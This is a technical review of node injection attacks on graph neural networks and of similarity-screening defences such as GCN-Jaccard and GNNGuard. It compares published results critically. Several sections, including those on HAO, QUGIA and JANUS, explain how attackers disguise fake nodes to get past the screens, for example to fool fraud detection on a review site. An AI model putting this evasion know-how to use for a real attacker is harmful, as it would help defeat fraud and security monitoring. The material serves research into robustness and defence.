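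An attacker who can query the real model doesn't need a surrogate. Ju and colleagues built the first such attack, GA2C (called G2A2C in later work). The attacker sees the graph and its features, submits altered versions, and reads the model's output.

G2A2C treats the attack as a sequence of moves. For each target, it generates features for a new node, then adds edges one at a time. The reward for each edge is the increase in the model's loss, plus a bonus if the prediction flips. The loss is measured against the model's original prediction, so the attacker doesn't need the true label. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total reward from any point in the sequence, and training reinforces moves that lead to more reward than the critic predicted. The attack stops when the prediction flips or the budget runs out.

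Ju and colleagues tested this on a GCN and the three small citation networks, with one to three injected nodes per target. Each injected node had as many edges and features as an average node in the graph. On Pubmed, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 61.3% with one node and 52.8% with three. On Citeseer, it fell from 70.3% to 62.6% and 51.8%. They also ran G-NIA through a surrogate model. With one node on Citeseer, it lowered accuracy only to 65.7%, so the GCN misclassified 34.3% of targets. That rate is far below G-NIA's best-known results but close to the 36.49% that Tao and colleagues found on the same dataset for a GAT unknown to the attacker.

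*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (July 2026) presents TIRBA, a successor to G2A2C. G2A2C finishes a node's features before choosing its edges. TIRBA can choose the two jointly because the parts of its network responsible for features and edges exchange information. It also steers the features towards the average of the class that the model ranks as second most likely for the target.

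With one node and one edge per target, TIRBA had the highest misclassification rate of the attacks compared, on all four citation datasets and against all four models. Against a GCN, it reached 73.98% on Citeseer, compared with 53.70% for G2A2C and 31.60% with no attack. Its highest figure was 93.98%, for a GAT on Pubmed. But several details complicate these results:

- TIRBA always connects the new node to the target first. With a budget of one edge, there is no edge left to choose, so the main results don't test joint selection at all. Removing the steering towards the second class weakened the attack more than removing any other component.
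- The budget also handicaps TDGIA, one of the rival attacks, whose main strength is deciding which of many targets to connect to.
- On Pubmed, random injection already caused misclassification rates of 61% to 64%. Well over half of the increase there required no clever design.
- The formula for TIRBA's features gives fractions between 0 and 1, and the paper doesn't mention rounding them, whereas Ju and colleagues do round theirs. If the experiments used fractions on datasets with binary features, TIRBA had the same advantage that inflated NIPA's results.

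Query access is also a fairly strong assumption. To test a candidate node on the review site, an attacker would have to open an account, post reviews and wait for a score that the site may never reveal. Reinforcement learning needs many such trials. The TIRBA paper assumes a limited number of queries but doesn't report how many the attack used.

*PEANUT* (March 2026) takes the opposite approach and needs a single query, with no surrogate and no training. In return, the attacker must see the model's output for every node in the graph. The attack is a short calculation:

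1. Query the model once and collect the outputs in a matrix Z, with one row per node.
2. Find the dominant eigenvector of ZZᵀ. This is a list with one number per node that captures the strongest pattern shared by the outputs.
3. Connect every injected node to the existing nodes, with edge weights proportional to those numbers. Replace any negative weights with zero.

For the simplified GCN without the nonlinear function, the paper proves that the attack of this kind that changes the outputs the most uses the dominant eigenvector of a similar matrix, built from the features and the model's weights. Since the attacker can't see the weights, PEANUT uses Z as a substitute. Changing the outputs as much as possible doesn't always change the predicted class.

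PEANUT's budget is much looser than it appears because its edges have fractional weights and the limit applies to the sum of the squared weights. A limit of 100 allows 100 edges with a weight of 1, or 10,000 edges with a weight of 0.1, whose combined weight is 1,000. On Cora, injecting nodes equal to 5% of the graph lowered the simplified GCN's accuracy by 41.58 points. Random fractional edges lowered it by 33.32 points, so most of the damage came from the fractional edges rather than the eigenvector. At 1%, PEANUT lowered accuracy by only 0.73 points, slightly less than random edges did. GraphSAGE, which divides by the total weight of a node's edges, lost only 3.11 points at 5%, but the loss rose to 54.52 points when the injected nodes had random features instead of zeros.

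These results don't apply to the review site, where a reviewer can't add a fraction of a review, but they do apply to graphs whose edges already have weights, such as road networks for traffic forecasting. In those tests, PEANUT often did worse than simply weighting edges by each node's number of neighbours.

### Nodes that carry text

All these attacks write numbers directly into the feature matrix. But in many graphs, those numbers come from text, and an attacker can only change the text.

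Suppose an attack on Citeseer requires a paper with 30 particular features set to 1. The attacker must write an abstract that includes the 30 corresponding words and none of the other 3,673 in the vocabulary. A bare list of those words would work, but a readable abstract on a plausible subject might not exist. The problem is worse when a language model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of continuous numbers. Changing one word shifts many of the numbers, so the attacker can't adjust them separately. Almost any vector an optimiser finds will lie between the embeddings of real texts, and the nearest real text may not fool the model.

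This affects G-NIA's best results too. The features in Reddit and ogbn-products come from the words in posts and product descriptions. Tao and colleagues kept each feature value within the range found in the graph, but this doesn't guarantee that any real post or description would produce the same combination of values. The success rates of nearly 100% therefore apply to an attacker who can choose any feature values within those ranges.

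*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) presents an attack on models in which a language model turns each node's text into an embedding and a GNN then passes the embeddings along edges. The attacker chooses a class for each injected node and draws its embedding from those of existing nodes in that class, because optimising embeddings directly might produce unrealistic ones. However, the attack doesn't produce any text. If an embedding is an exact copy, a matching text exists, but someone else has already published it, and paraphrasing it would change the embedding.

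GraphTextack is a poisoning attack that uses queries and evolutionary search. It creates a population of candidate nodes, each with a set of edges and a class. It scores them, keeps the best, combines pairs of them, makes random changes, and repeats. Retraining the model for every candidate would take too long, so the score is an indirect measure:

**fitness = α · (average change in confidence within two hops) + β · PageRank**

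The first term measures how much the model's confidence in its predictions changes near the new node. It counts both increases and decreases, so a candidate can score well by raising the model's confidence in correct predictions. PageRank measures how central the new node is.

Ma and colleagues tested GraphTextack on five datasets. With a 5% injection budget, the accuracy of One-for-all, one of their two target models, fell from 71.65% to 42.05% on PubMed and from 75.44% to 66.61% on ogbn-arxiv. GraphTextack usually beat the 12 other attacks they compared, but by a small margin. On PubMed, a simple rule that favours connecting to nodes that already have many connections accounted for about 70% of the damage without any queries. WTGIA, an earlier text-level attack, did slightly better than GraphTextack on the Wikipedia dataset WikiCS with injection budgets of 3% and 5%.

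### Which results can be compared?

Five of these attacks have published results on Cora. After converting them all to accuracy, they look like a ranking:

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Injected nodes | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' greedy attack | 81% | 3% | about 68 for 100 targets | GCN |
| TIRBA | 80.2% | 36.2% | one per target, with one edge | GCN |
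| PEANUT | 86.9% | 45.3% | 135 for the whole graph, with fractional edges | simplified GCN |
| G2A2C | 81.5% | 57.1% | up to three per target | GCN |
| GraphTextack | 81.0% | 62.0% | 5% budget for the whole graph | One-for-all, trained after the injection |

The order means very little because the attacks were tested under different conditions. Wang and colleagues' attacker could calculate gradients on the target model, while the others worked from its outputs. GraphTextack was tested on a different kind of model, which was trained on the attacked graph.

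The biggest difference is whether the budget applies to each target or to the whole graph. G2A2C and TIRBA attack one target, record the result, and start again with a clean graph. Attacking all 1,000 of Ju and colleagues' test papers at once, with three nodes each, could take 3,000 injected nodes, which is more than Cora contains. The *PEANUT* experiments gave G2A2C a whole-graph budget. With 135 injected nodes, it lowered the simplified GCN's accuracy on Cora by 9.78 points, compared with 24.4 in Ju and colleagues' own test on an ordinary GCN.

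A budget per target makes sense for a fraudster who wants to protect one account. G-NIA and TIRBA show that one injected node is often enough when the target has few neighbours, but neither paper tested targets with hundreds of neighbours separately or checked that a real user could produce the injected node's features. A budget for the whole graph makes sense for an attacker who wants to make the site's model useless. TDGIA's results are the best guide to this case because they come from a large graph with ordinary edges, defended models and fewer than one new edge per target.

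## How does similarity screening of the input graph work, and what does it stop?

If an attacker cares only about damage, the injected nodes usually have features very unlike those of their targets. Similarity screening exploits this. The defender scores how alike connected nodes are, compares each score with a threshold, and acts on anything that falls below it. There are three possible actions:

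- **Cut an edge.** Both nodes stay in the graph, but the model ignores the link between them. A mistake costs the model one piece of evidence.
- **Reject a node.** The node disappears along with all its edges. On the review site, a mistake shuts out a real customer.
- **Reject the whole graph.** The model makes no prediction at all.

Rejecting a whole graph makes sense when every input is a separate graph. Some fake-news detectors, for example, use one graph for the spread of each story. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked such detectors by injecting nodes and found that changing 2% of the edges could halve accuracy. A defender could set one suspicious story aside and still classify the rest. The review site has only one graph, so rejecting it would take the model offline.

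Chen and colleagues call an attack unnoticeable if it changes the distribution of homophily scores across all nodes by less than a set amount. A defender could use this to screen whole graphs, rejecting any where the distribution changes more. But they use the definition to constrain attackers and didn't test it as a detector. A few fake accounts in a graph of millions would also barely change the distribution. Most work on screening is about removing edges.

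### Jaccard and cosine similarity

When features record only whether a word is present, the usual score is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two nodes share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Words missing from both don't count, which matters in Cora because any two papers lack most of the 1,433 vocabulary words.

Suppose the target is a paper with the words {a, b, c, d}, and the defender cuts edges with a Jaccard score below 0.2:

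| Neighbour | Words | Jaccard | Cosine | Result at Jaccard 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on the same subject | {a, b, e, f} | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.50 | kept |
| Injected paper | {d, x, y, z} | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0.25 | cut |
| Honest paper on another subject | {d, p, q, r} | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0.25 | cut |

The screen stops the attack but also removes a legitimate citation. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the citation but also admit the injected paper. No threshold can separate the two papers, because they have the same score.

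Cosine similarity also works for continuous features. It divides the dot product of two feature vectors by the product of their lengths, which gives a value between −1 and 1. Thresholds don't carry over between Jaccard and cosine similarity. A cosine threshold of 0.2 would keep all three neighbours. For two papers with equal numbers of words, cosine equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score, so a Jaccard threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine threshold of 0.33.

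### GCN-Jaccard: filtering before the model runs

The simplest screen came from studying attacks. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that attacks on existing graphs mostly added edges, which tended to join nodes with little in common. In one case, Nettack linked a paper to two others that shared no words with it, and deleted its link to a paper with a Jaccard similarity score of 0.113.

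They then let a GCN learn a weight for every edge. A target that Nettack had pushed into the wrong class with a confidence of 0.998 returned to the right class with a confidence of 0.912, and most of the low-similarity edges ended up with low weights. A fixed rule could do much the same job more cheaply, so they proposed GCN-Jaccard:

1. Calculate the Jaccard score of every edge.
2. Delete the edges with a score of 0, or below some other chosen threshold.
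3. Train an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

Similarity screening takes one pass over the edges and leaves the model unchanged. But at the original threshold of 0, it removes only edges between nodes with nothing in common. The injected paper {d, x, y, z} would stay connected because of its single shared word.

### GNNGuard: reweighting at every layer

Zhang and Zitnik, in *GNNGUARD* (2020), moved the screen inside the model. GNNGuard recalculates similarity at each layer from the current representations, so from the second layer onwards it compares nodes that already contain information from their neighbours. Each layer has four steps:

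1. Calculate the cosine similarity s(u, v) between node u and each neighbour v.
2. Convert the similarities into weights that sum to 1:

For a neighbour v of node u, α(u, v) = [s(u, v) / Σ s(u, w)] × N/(N + 1), and for the node itself, α(u, u) = 1/(N + 1).

The sum runs over all of u's neighbours w, and N is the number of neighbours with non-zero similarity.
3. Cut the edge by setting its weight to zero if **σ(c₁α(u, v) + c₂α(v, u)) < P₀**. The model learns c₁ and c₂, σ is a nonlinear function, and the user picks the threshold P₀. The rule uses both weights because each depends on a different node's neighbours, so they usually differ.
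4. Blend the result with the previous layer's weight: **ωₖ = βωₖ₋₁ + (1 − β)αₖ**, where k is the layer and αₖ is the weight after any cutting. The model learns β, which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 in the first layer.

The model then multiplies each neighbour's message by ω. Zhang and Zitnik added step 4 because cutting many edges at once can destabilise training. Because of this step, an edge cut only in the second layer keeps part of its first-layer weight.

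In the word example, the three neighbours have cosine scores of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Step 2 gives the paper on the same subject a weight of 0.375, the injected paper and the other honest paper 0.1875 each, and the target 0.25. A plain mean would give each of the four 0.25, so reweighting alone reduces the injected paper's influence by only a quarter.

These weights are relative, which is a weakness when the target has few neighbours. If an injected node is the target's only neighbour, any positive similarity gives the injected node a weight of 1/2. The cutting rule may not help, because it uses the same relative weights.

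EGNNGuard, a faster version by Chen and colleagues, uses an absolute threshold τ instead. At each layer, it drops every neighbour whose cosine similarity is τ or lower and weights the rest by similarity. It also compares only connected nodes, whereas the released GNNGuard code compares every pair in the graph. On Cora, this made training more than 30 times faster. A third design, RGAT, applies a threshold to the original features and gives all remaining neighbours equal weight.

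### Testing nodes instead of edges

A defender can also score a node against its whole neighbourhood. As a formula, Chen and colleagues' homophily score for node u is

**h(u) = cos(Xᵤ, Σ Xⱼ/√(dⱼdᵤ))**

where the sum runs over u's neighbours j, X holds the features and d the numbers of neighbours. Because injection tends to create a group of nodes with unusually low scores, a simple rule is to calculate h for every node in trusted data and reject any new node that scores below all of them.

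The rule should apply only to new nodes. An injected neighbour has a low score itself and also lowers the target's score. If the rule covered existing accounts, an attacker could get a real customer rejected by attaching fake accounts to theirs.

Node and edge screens can give different results. Suppose a new paper has four words and cites three four-word papers on unrelated subjects, sharing one word with each. Each edge has a cosine score of 0.25. Together, the cited papers contain the three shared words, so if they have equal numbers of neighbours, the new paper's node score is 3/(2√12), or 0.43. At a threshold of 0.3, an edge screen would cut all three links, while a node screen would accept the paper. Chen and colleagues mention outlier detection as a possible defence, but the screens in their experiments all work on edges.

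DETECTA, which Xu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, introduced, looks for the victims of an attack rather than the nodes that carried it out. The idea is that a victim's neighbourhood contains two camps, with the original neighbours supporting the correct class and the attacker's additions supporting another. It works as follows:

1. Train a simplified GCN on the graph, which may already contain an attack.
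2. Optionally, shortlist nodes that disagree with their neighbours. For each node, predict the class probabilities with its edges and again without them. The largest increase in any class's probability is the node's disagreement score.
3. For each neighbour of a candidate node, calculate class scores from the neighbour's own features and those of nodes reached by short random walks from it. This makes the neighbour's scores less noisy.
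4. Measure how widely the neighbours' scores vary along the direction in which they differ most, and rank the candidates by this variance.

Suppose the model gives a fake account's three neighbours probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for "fake". The variance is about 0.002. Adding a neighbour with a probability of 0.1 raises it to 0.11, about fifty times as high. But if the account had no neighbours before the attack, a single injected node's probability would have no others to be compared with, and only the optional second step could reveal the problem.

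The published tests of DETECTA used only attacks that add or delete edges between existing nodes. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen victim ranks above a randomly chosen unaffected node. Across four citation datasets and five attacks, DETECTA averaged 84.8%, compared with 68.5% for ranking nodes by the average Jaccard score of their edges. On Cora, one version reached 93.9% against Nettack. This is less useful than it sounds, because only 40 of the 2,485 papers were victims, and at that AUC the average victim has about 150 unaffected papers ranked above it. When the attacker changed only edges that didn't touch the victim, the same version scored just 65% to 72%.

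### Setting the threshold

If the site has a graph that its staff trust, they can score every edge and set the threshold at the lowest score. Chen and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their earlier comparison and with features that encode each node's class directly, injection harms a model screened this way no more than modification does. These idealised features make the rule look more precise than it is. With these features and C classes, every pair of nodes from different classes has a similarity of −1/(C − 1), which becomes the lowest score if the trusted graph contains even one honest edge between classes. Because the rule cuts edges at the threshold as well as below it, it would then remove every honest edge between classes.

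The lowest-score rule produces few false alarms when applied to nodes. If new honest accounts resemble the n trusted ones, the chance that the next one scores below all of them is at most 1/(n + 1), or about 0.1% with 1,000 accounts. The drawback is that the most unusual honest account sets the threshold for everyone. If an attacker has already slipped a fake account into the trusted data, that account may set the threshold instead.

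For edges, the lowest score can be too low to be a useful cutoff. In *Talos* (2024), Li, Wu and colleagues counted 548 linked pairs in Cora with a Jaccard score below 0.01, roughly a tenth of the edges. Two papers that share a word would need more than 100 distinct words between them to score that low, so most of these pairs probably share none. If so, the lowest score is zero, and one shared word is enough to pass.

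A stricter defender could set the threshold at the 5th percentile of trusted edges, accepting the loss of 5% of honest edges. The defender can't tell from trusted data how many attacks this would miss, since that depends on the attacker. Suppose a graph has 10,000 honest edges and 100 malicious ones, and the screen removes 90 of the malicious edges along with 500 honest ones. About 85% of the edges it removes are then harmless. That rate may be acceptable for removing edges, since most nodes have others, but it would be hard to justify for closing accounts.

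Li and colleagues measured this trade-off for a modification attack that changed 25% of edges. They compared the shares of added and original edges that fell below each Jaccard threshold. The share of added edges was higher by at most 46 percentage points on Cora, 39 on Amazon Photo and 38 on Amazon Computers (the last two are networks of products that customers buy together). A threshold that caught 80% of the added edges in Cora would therefore have removed at least 34% of the original ones. Injected nodes should be easier to screen out if the attacker ignores similarity, because their features don't have to come from a real node.

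### Results against injected nodes

The best evidence on injection comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran five attacks that did not require injected nodes to resemble their targets. They used TDGIA, three attacks of their own design, and PGD, which placed edges at random and optimised only the features. All five were evasion attacks planned on a surrogate GCN. The attacker could give each injected node any feature values between the lowest and highest in the graph, and on Cora could add 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each.

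In the table below, the screened model is GNNGuard, or EGNNGuard on large graphs. There are no full results for an ordinary GCN, so the table compares the screened model with RobustGCN, which represents nodes as probability distributions to absorb the effect of an attack but doesn't screen edges. The last column shows results for a neural network that ignores edges. Ranges cover the five attacks, and all figures are percentages.

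| Dataset | Screened, clean | Screened, attacked | RobustGCN, clean | RobustGCN, attacked | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.6 | 83.1–83.6 | 84.6 | 62.7–71.3 | 61.8 |
| Citeseer | 74.8 | 74.7–74.8 | 75.5 | 34.7–40.2 | 65.6 |
| Amazon Computers | 91.6 | 84.9–88.3 | 92.2 | 66.0–71.9 | 84.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv, 800 targets | 69.4 | 63.7–69.3 | 67.7 | 35.0–44.3 | 52.5 |
| Aminer, 800 targets | 57.3 | 49.0–53.2 | not reported | not reported | 32.8 |
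| Reddit, 800 targets | 94.1 | 91.3–92.4 | 95.1 | 84.8–90.2 | 70.7 |

On Cora and Citeseer, screening stopped these attacks almost completely. On Citeseer, TDGIA cut RobustGCN's accuracy from 75.46% to 37.94%, but lowered the screened model's by only 0.02 percentage points. An undefended GCN would probably have done worse than RobustGCN. On Cora, the undefended GCN averaged 36.62% accuracy across a wider set of attacks, compared with 64.96% for GNNGuard. That set included attacks built to pass the screen, so the 64.96% figure understates GNNGuard's accuracy against attacks that ignore similarity.

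On Amazon Computers, the screened model was less than one percentage point more accurate under the strongest attacks than the network that ignores edges, so using the graph gave almost no benefit. Adding layer normalisation to the screened model restored its accuracy to about 91.2% under all five attacks. On Aminer, another citation network, the model with screening alone also lost 4 to 8 points, while the average across all the models tested there fell from 62.4% to between 24.7% and 32.8%.

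It isn't clear why some graphs are harder to protect. Connected nodes have fairly dissimilar features in both Amazon Computers and Reddit, where the average node homophily is 0.31, compared with 0.90 in Citeseer. Screening still worked well on Reddit, perhaps because the attacker could add only 0.26% as many edges as the graph already had, compared with 18% in Amazon Computers.

The screens had an advantage in these tests because Chen and colleagues chose thresholds that worked well on both clean data and data attacked with PGD, one of the five attacks tested. A real site might have no examples of the attack it will face. The chosen thresholds were 0.1 for most graphs and 0.15 for Amazon Computers and Reddit.

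The effect of screening on accuracy on clean graphs varied. On Cora, an ordinary GCN reached 84.99%, GNNGuard 83.58% and EGNNGuard 84.45%. RGAT reached 85.75%, slightly higher than the GCN, but it also uses layer normalisation, so the gain may not come from screening. On Aminer, before any attack, the screened model was about five points less accurate than the average of all the models tested.

### Results obtained only on modified edges

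GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard are known largely for their results against modification attacks. Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of two citation networks and retrained the model after each attack. Without the filter, the GCN classified at most 5% of these nodes correctly. With edges of zero similarity removed, it classified 60% to 77.5% correctly in Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, and 77.5% to 82.5% in Citeseer. The filter barely changed accuracy on clean data, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% in Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% in Citeseer, though these averages leave out unusually poor training runs.

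Li and colleagues, who include the lead author of the GCN-Jaccard paper, found a higher cost when they compared both defences with a new one of their own. They used Metattack, which changes edges before training to lower accuracy across the whole graph. These are the accuracies on Cora:

| Edges changed | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.11% | 80.89% | 76.62% |
| 5% | 79.38% | 79.31% | 75.00% |
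| 10% | 75.31% | 77.08% | 74.84% |
| 15% | 64.16% | 72.90% | 71.00% |
| 25% | 52.44% | 60.96% | 65.81% |

Neither screen was worth using until the attacker had changed more than 5% of the edges, and GNNGuard was worth using only above 10%. A site that is rarely attacked would therefore lose accuracy most of the time. The loss was much smaller on the two Amazon graphs, where GCN-Jaccard lost less than one point on clean data and GNNGuard at most 0.6. GNNGuard's large loss on Cora may depend on the settings as much as on the method, since Chen and colleagues measured a loss of only 1.4 points.

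### Graphs whose linked nodes normally differ

Some graphs mostly connect nodes from different classes, a property called heterophily. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) explains that averaging over such neighbours can make nodes of different classes harder to tell apart. A similarity screen faces a further problem on these graphs, since legitimate edges may look just like an attack.

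Whether this happens depends on nodes' features rather than their labels. Chen and colleagues tested two graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, in which only about a quarter of edges join nodes with the same label. Their average feature-based homophily was still around 0.6, about twice that of Amazon Computers, so a screen could still use feature similarity. On Chameleon, the best screened model scored about 61.9% both before and after the five attacks, while the average across all models fell from 62.6% to between 33% and 41%. Screening reduced accuracy on unattacked graphs more than it did for most of the other datasets. Before any attack, the best unscreened model was more accurate than the best screened one by at least 3 points on Chameleon and 6.5 points on Squirrel. The threshold also needed adjusting, and 0.05 worked best on Chameleon.

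If neighbours have different features as well as different labels, the defender needs another measure of similarity. Zhang and Zitnik suggest comparing structural roles, the positions of nodes in their local networks. Two accounts could count as similar because each links several separate groups of customers, even if their profiles have nothing in common. Zhang and Zitnik report that this protected a heterophilic graph, but only against modified edges.

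Fraud networks may be the hardest case. On the review site, the edge between account 4, which is fake, and account 3, which belongs to a real customer, is genuine evidence about account 4. If the staff set the threshold using edges between real customers, the screen might cut that edge even when no attack is under way. None of the eight graphs in Chen and colleagues' experiments is a fraud network, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

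## Can injected nodes be made similar enough to pass the screen?

In the word example, the screen cut an injected paper with the words {d, x, y, z} because it shared only one word with the target, {a, b, c, d}. The attacker can replace x with b. The new paper, {b, d, y, z}, shares two words with the target out of six distinct words across both papers, so its Jaccard score is 2/6, or 0.33. The honest paper on the same subject, {a, b, e, f}, has the same score, so any threshold that cuts one also cuts the other.

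The replacement makes the injected paper less harmful, though. Suppose the model gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of all the words in the target and its neighbours, and predicts the correct class if the total is positive. The words a and c are strong evidence for the correct class and have a weight of +2 each. The words b and d are common and have a weight of +0.5 each, while x, y and z have a weight of −2 each. The total for the target and its honest neighbours is 10.

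| Injected paper | Jaccard | Score | Papers needed to make the total negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| {d, x, y, z} | 0.14 | −5.5 | 2, if there is no screen |
| {b, d, y, z} | 0.33 | −3 | 4 |
| {a, c, y, z} | 0.33 | 0 | no number is enough |

Passing the screen doubles the number of papers the attacker needs. The screen would be useless if the attacker shared words a and c with the target instead of b and d. Jaccard similarity counts every shared word equally, but the model gives some words more weight than others, so a well-informed attacker matches the target on words that hardly affect the prediction.

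Continuous features allow a more exact calculation. Suppose the model scores a node by the dot product of its features with a weight vector, both vectors have length 1, and the target's features have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the weights. Without a screen, the attacker can point the injected node's features directly away from the weights and get a score of −1. If the node's cosine similarity with the target must be at least τ, the lowest possible score is 0.5τ − 0.87√(1 − τ²). This is −0.81 at a threshold of 0.1, −0.75 at 0.2 and −0.5 at 0.5, and it reaches zero at about 0.87. Chen and colleagues used thresholds of 0.2 or lower, which in this example would leave the attacker with at least about three-quarters of the original strength. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so an attacker could recover some of the loss by using larger feature values, if the permitted range allows.

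### Adding similarity to the attacker's objective

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, the Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO). Instead of the attack loss alone, HAO minimises

**attack loss − λ × (average homophily of the injected nodes)**

where homophily is Chen and colleagues' feature-based score. Subtracting this term penalises the attacker for lost homophily, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is zero, HAO is the same as the original attack. The aim is homophily unnoticeability, or little change in the graph's homophily scores. Chen and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict limit because ordinary attacks make injected nodes so dissimilar that enforcing a limit afterwards would simply remove all of their edges.

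They added HAO to the same five attacks that the screens had largely stopped. The ranges below are the percentage accuracy of screened models across the five attacks. The first three rows are for GNNGuard, and the last three are for whichever screened model did best.

| Dataset | Attacked without HAO | Attacked with HAO | Network that ignores edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.1–83.6 | 39.9–50.8 | 61.8 |
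| Citeseer | 74.7–74.8 | 21.7–36.5 | 65.6 |
| Amazon Computers | 84.9–88.3 | 54.3–68.8 | 84.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv, 800 targets | 63.7–69.3 | 36.1–42.6 | 52.5 |
| Aminer, 800 targets | 49.0–53.2 | 22.5–41.1 | 32.8 |
| Reddit, 800 targets | 91.3–92.4 | 46.8–80.7 | 70.7 |

On the first four graphs, every attack with HAO made the screened model less accurate than a network that ignores edges. On Chameleon, the best screened model kept its accuracy of about 61.9% under the original attacks, but its accuracy fell to between 36.9% and 52.8% when the attacks used HAO.

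GNNGuard also did worse than RobustGCN, which has no screen, against all five HAO attacks on both Cora and Citeseer. An attacker who chose the best of the ten attacks, with or without HAO, would have cut GNNGuard to 39.9% on Cora and 21.7% on Citeseer, and RobustGCN to 61.6% on Cora and 34.7% on Citeseer. A defender who expected an informed attacker would therefore have been better off with RobustGCN than with GNNGuard.

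RGAT did better than the other screens on Citeseer, where its accuracy was 60.9% to 70.2% under HAO, compared with 68.4% to 71.0% without it. Its threshold on that graph was 0.2, twice GNNGuard's, which may have helped, but the two screens also differ in design, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the differences separately. On Cora, RGAT's accuracy fell to between 42.2% and 57.0% under HAO.

As λ rises, an attack with HAO does more damage to screened models but less to an ordinary GCN. On Citeseer, for example, TDGIA cut RobustGCN's accuracy to 37.9% without HAO but only to 47.4% with it. An attacker who doesn't know whether the site uses a screen therefore has to guess whether HAO will help.

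Researchers were trying other disguises at about the same time. GANI, a 2022 poisoning attack by Fang and colleagues, copies the degrees of real nodes and builds features from statistics about the class the attacker wants the model to predict. CANA, published in 2022 by the group that developed G-NIA, makes an injected node and its immediate neighbours resemble the surroundings of real nodes. Like HAO, it can be added to an existing attack. NICKI, published in 2023, poisons the training graph to cause errors in a particular class.

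### Starting from a copy of the target

HAO starts with a harmful node and pulls it towards its neighbours. An attacker can also start with a perfectly similar node and make it harmful. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced such an attack, QUGIA. Each injected node starts with a copy of its target's features and connects to the target and some of the target's neighbours. The attack then changes a fixed number of features, querying the model to learn which changes do the most damage. In the word example, four changes turn a copy of {a, b, c, d} into {b, d, y, z} by removing a and c and adding y and z.

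Liu and colleagues tested QUGIA on three undefended models (GCN, GAT and APPNP) and three screened ones (GNNGuard, EGNNGuard and RGAT). These are the average scores when the attacker injects nodes equal to 5% of the graph, with lower scores meaning more damage:

| Dataset and models | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO | QUGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, undefended | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.815 |
| Cora, screened | 0.984 | 0.909 | 0.818 |
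| ogbn-arxiv, undefended | 0.900 | 0.934 | 0.778 |
| ogbn-arxiv, screened | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.765 |

Liu and colleagues call these scores accuracy, but the numbers are probably relative to each model's performance before the attack. Some of the Citeseer scores are 1.000, although models usually classify only about 75% of that graph's nodes correctly.

The results confirm that adding HAO weakens attacks on undefended models. It reduced TDGIA's damage by roughly a third on both graphs in the table, and also weakened the two other attacks Liu and colleagues combined it with. QUGIA did about as much damage to screened models as to undefended ones, and it did more damage than TDGIA to both.

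Making injected nodes similar may still weaken QUGIA. QUGIA gets feedback from the real model, which may help explain its results, while TDGIA works through a surrogate, although Liu and colleagues gave the surrogate the same architecture as the target model. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because G2A2C had the same query limit per node and scored only 0.953 on undefended models and 0.982 on screened ones on Cora. But G2A2C attacks one target at a time, which wastes much of a budget meant for the whole graph. The fairest test would compare QUGIA with a version that could change any number of features, but the main results don't include that comparison.

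### Imitating the wider graph

A set of injected nodes may look suspicious together even if each one resembles its neighbours. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *JANUS* with two constraints. The first keeps each injected node's features close to those of well-connected real nodes near the target. For the second, they train another neural network to distinguish the altered graph from the original, and train the attack to fool it.

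On a sample of ogbn-products, an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, had an AUC of 0.90 for nodes injected by TDGIA plus HAO, so it could usually tell them from real ones. For nodes injected by JANUS, the AUC was 0.48, about the same as guessing. Nodes that pass a similarity screen can therefore still be easy to find by other means, but better-disguised nodes can evade both.

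Zhang and colleagues tested JANUS against GNNGuard and against FLAG, which trains a model on deliberately altered features and is not a screen. With GNNGuard on Citeseer, the model misclassified 60.4% of targets under JANUS, 49.6% under TDGIA with HAO and 45.8% under plain TDGIA. On the ogbn-products sample, the rates were 93.2%, 90.9% and 80.5%. The attack budgets were very large. The attacker added 1,000 nodes to Citeseer's 3,327, while Chen and colleagues allowed 90. In the ogbn-products sample, the attacker added 2,099 nodes to 10,494, with seven edges each. With that budget, the model misclassified most targets even under plain TDGIA, which does not disguise its nodes.

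Zhang and colleagues argue that stealth makes an attack more effective, without a trade-off. With one node and one edge per target on Citeseer, JANUS made an undefended GCN misclassify 66.9% of targets when it used both stealth constraints. This fell to 58.3% without the constraint on features, 52.6% without the constraint on the whole graph, and 43.2% without either.

The results don't support such a general claim. The best constrained attack can't do more damage than the best unconstrained one, because an unconstrained attacker could choose the same nodes. The constraints must have helped the search find good attacks it would otherwise have missed. G2A2C, which also uses reinforcement learning but has neither constraint, reached 50.3% in the same setting, so an unconstrained attack can achieve more than 43.2%.

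### One edge per injected node

*Single-Edge Node Injection Threats to GNN-Based Security Monitoring in Industrial Graph Systems* (Liang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who registers counterfeit sensors or gateways on an industrial network. New connections may need approval, so the attack, SEGIA, gives each injected node exactly one edge. The attack loss penalises an injected node for being unlike the node it connects to. The surrogate model also removes edges between dissimilar nodes, so the attacker plans for a screen from the start. A moderate penalty worked best, and a larger one weakened the attack.

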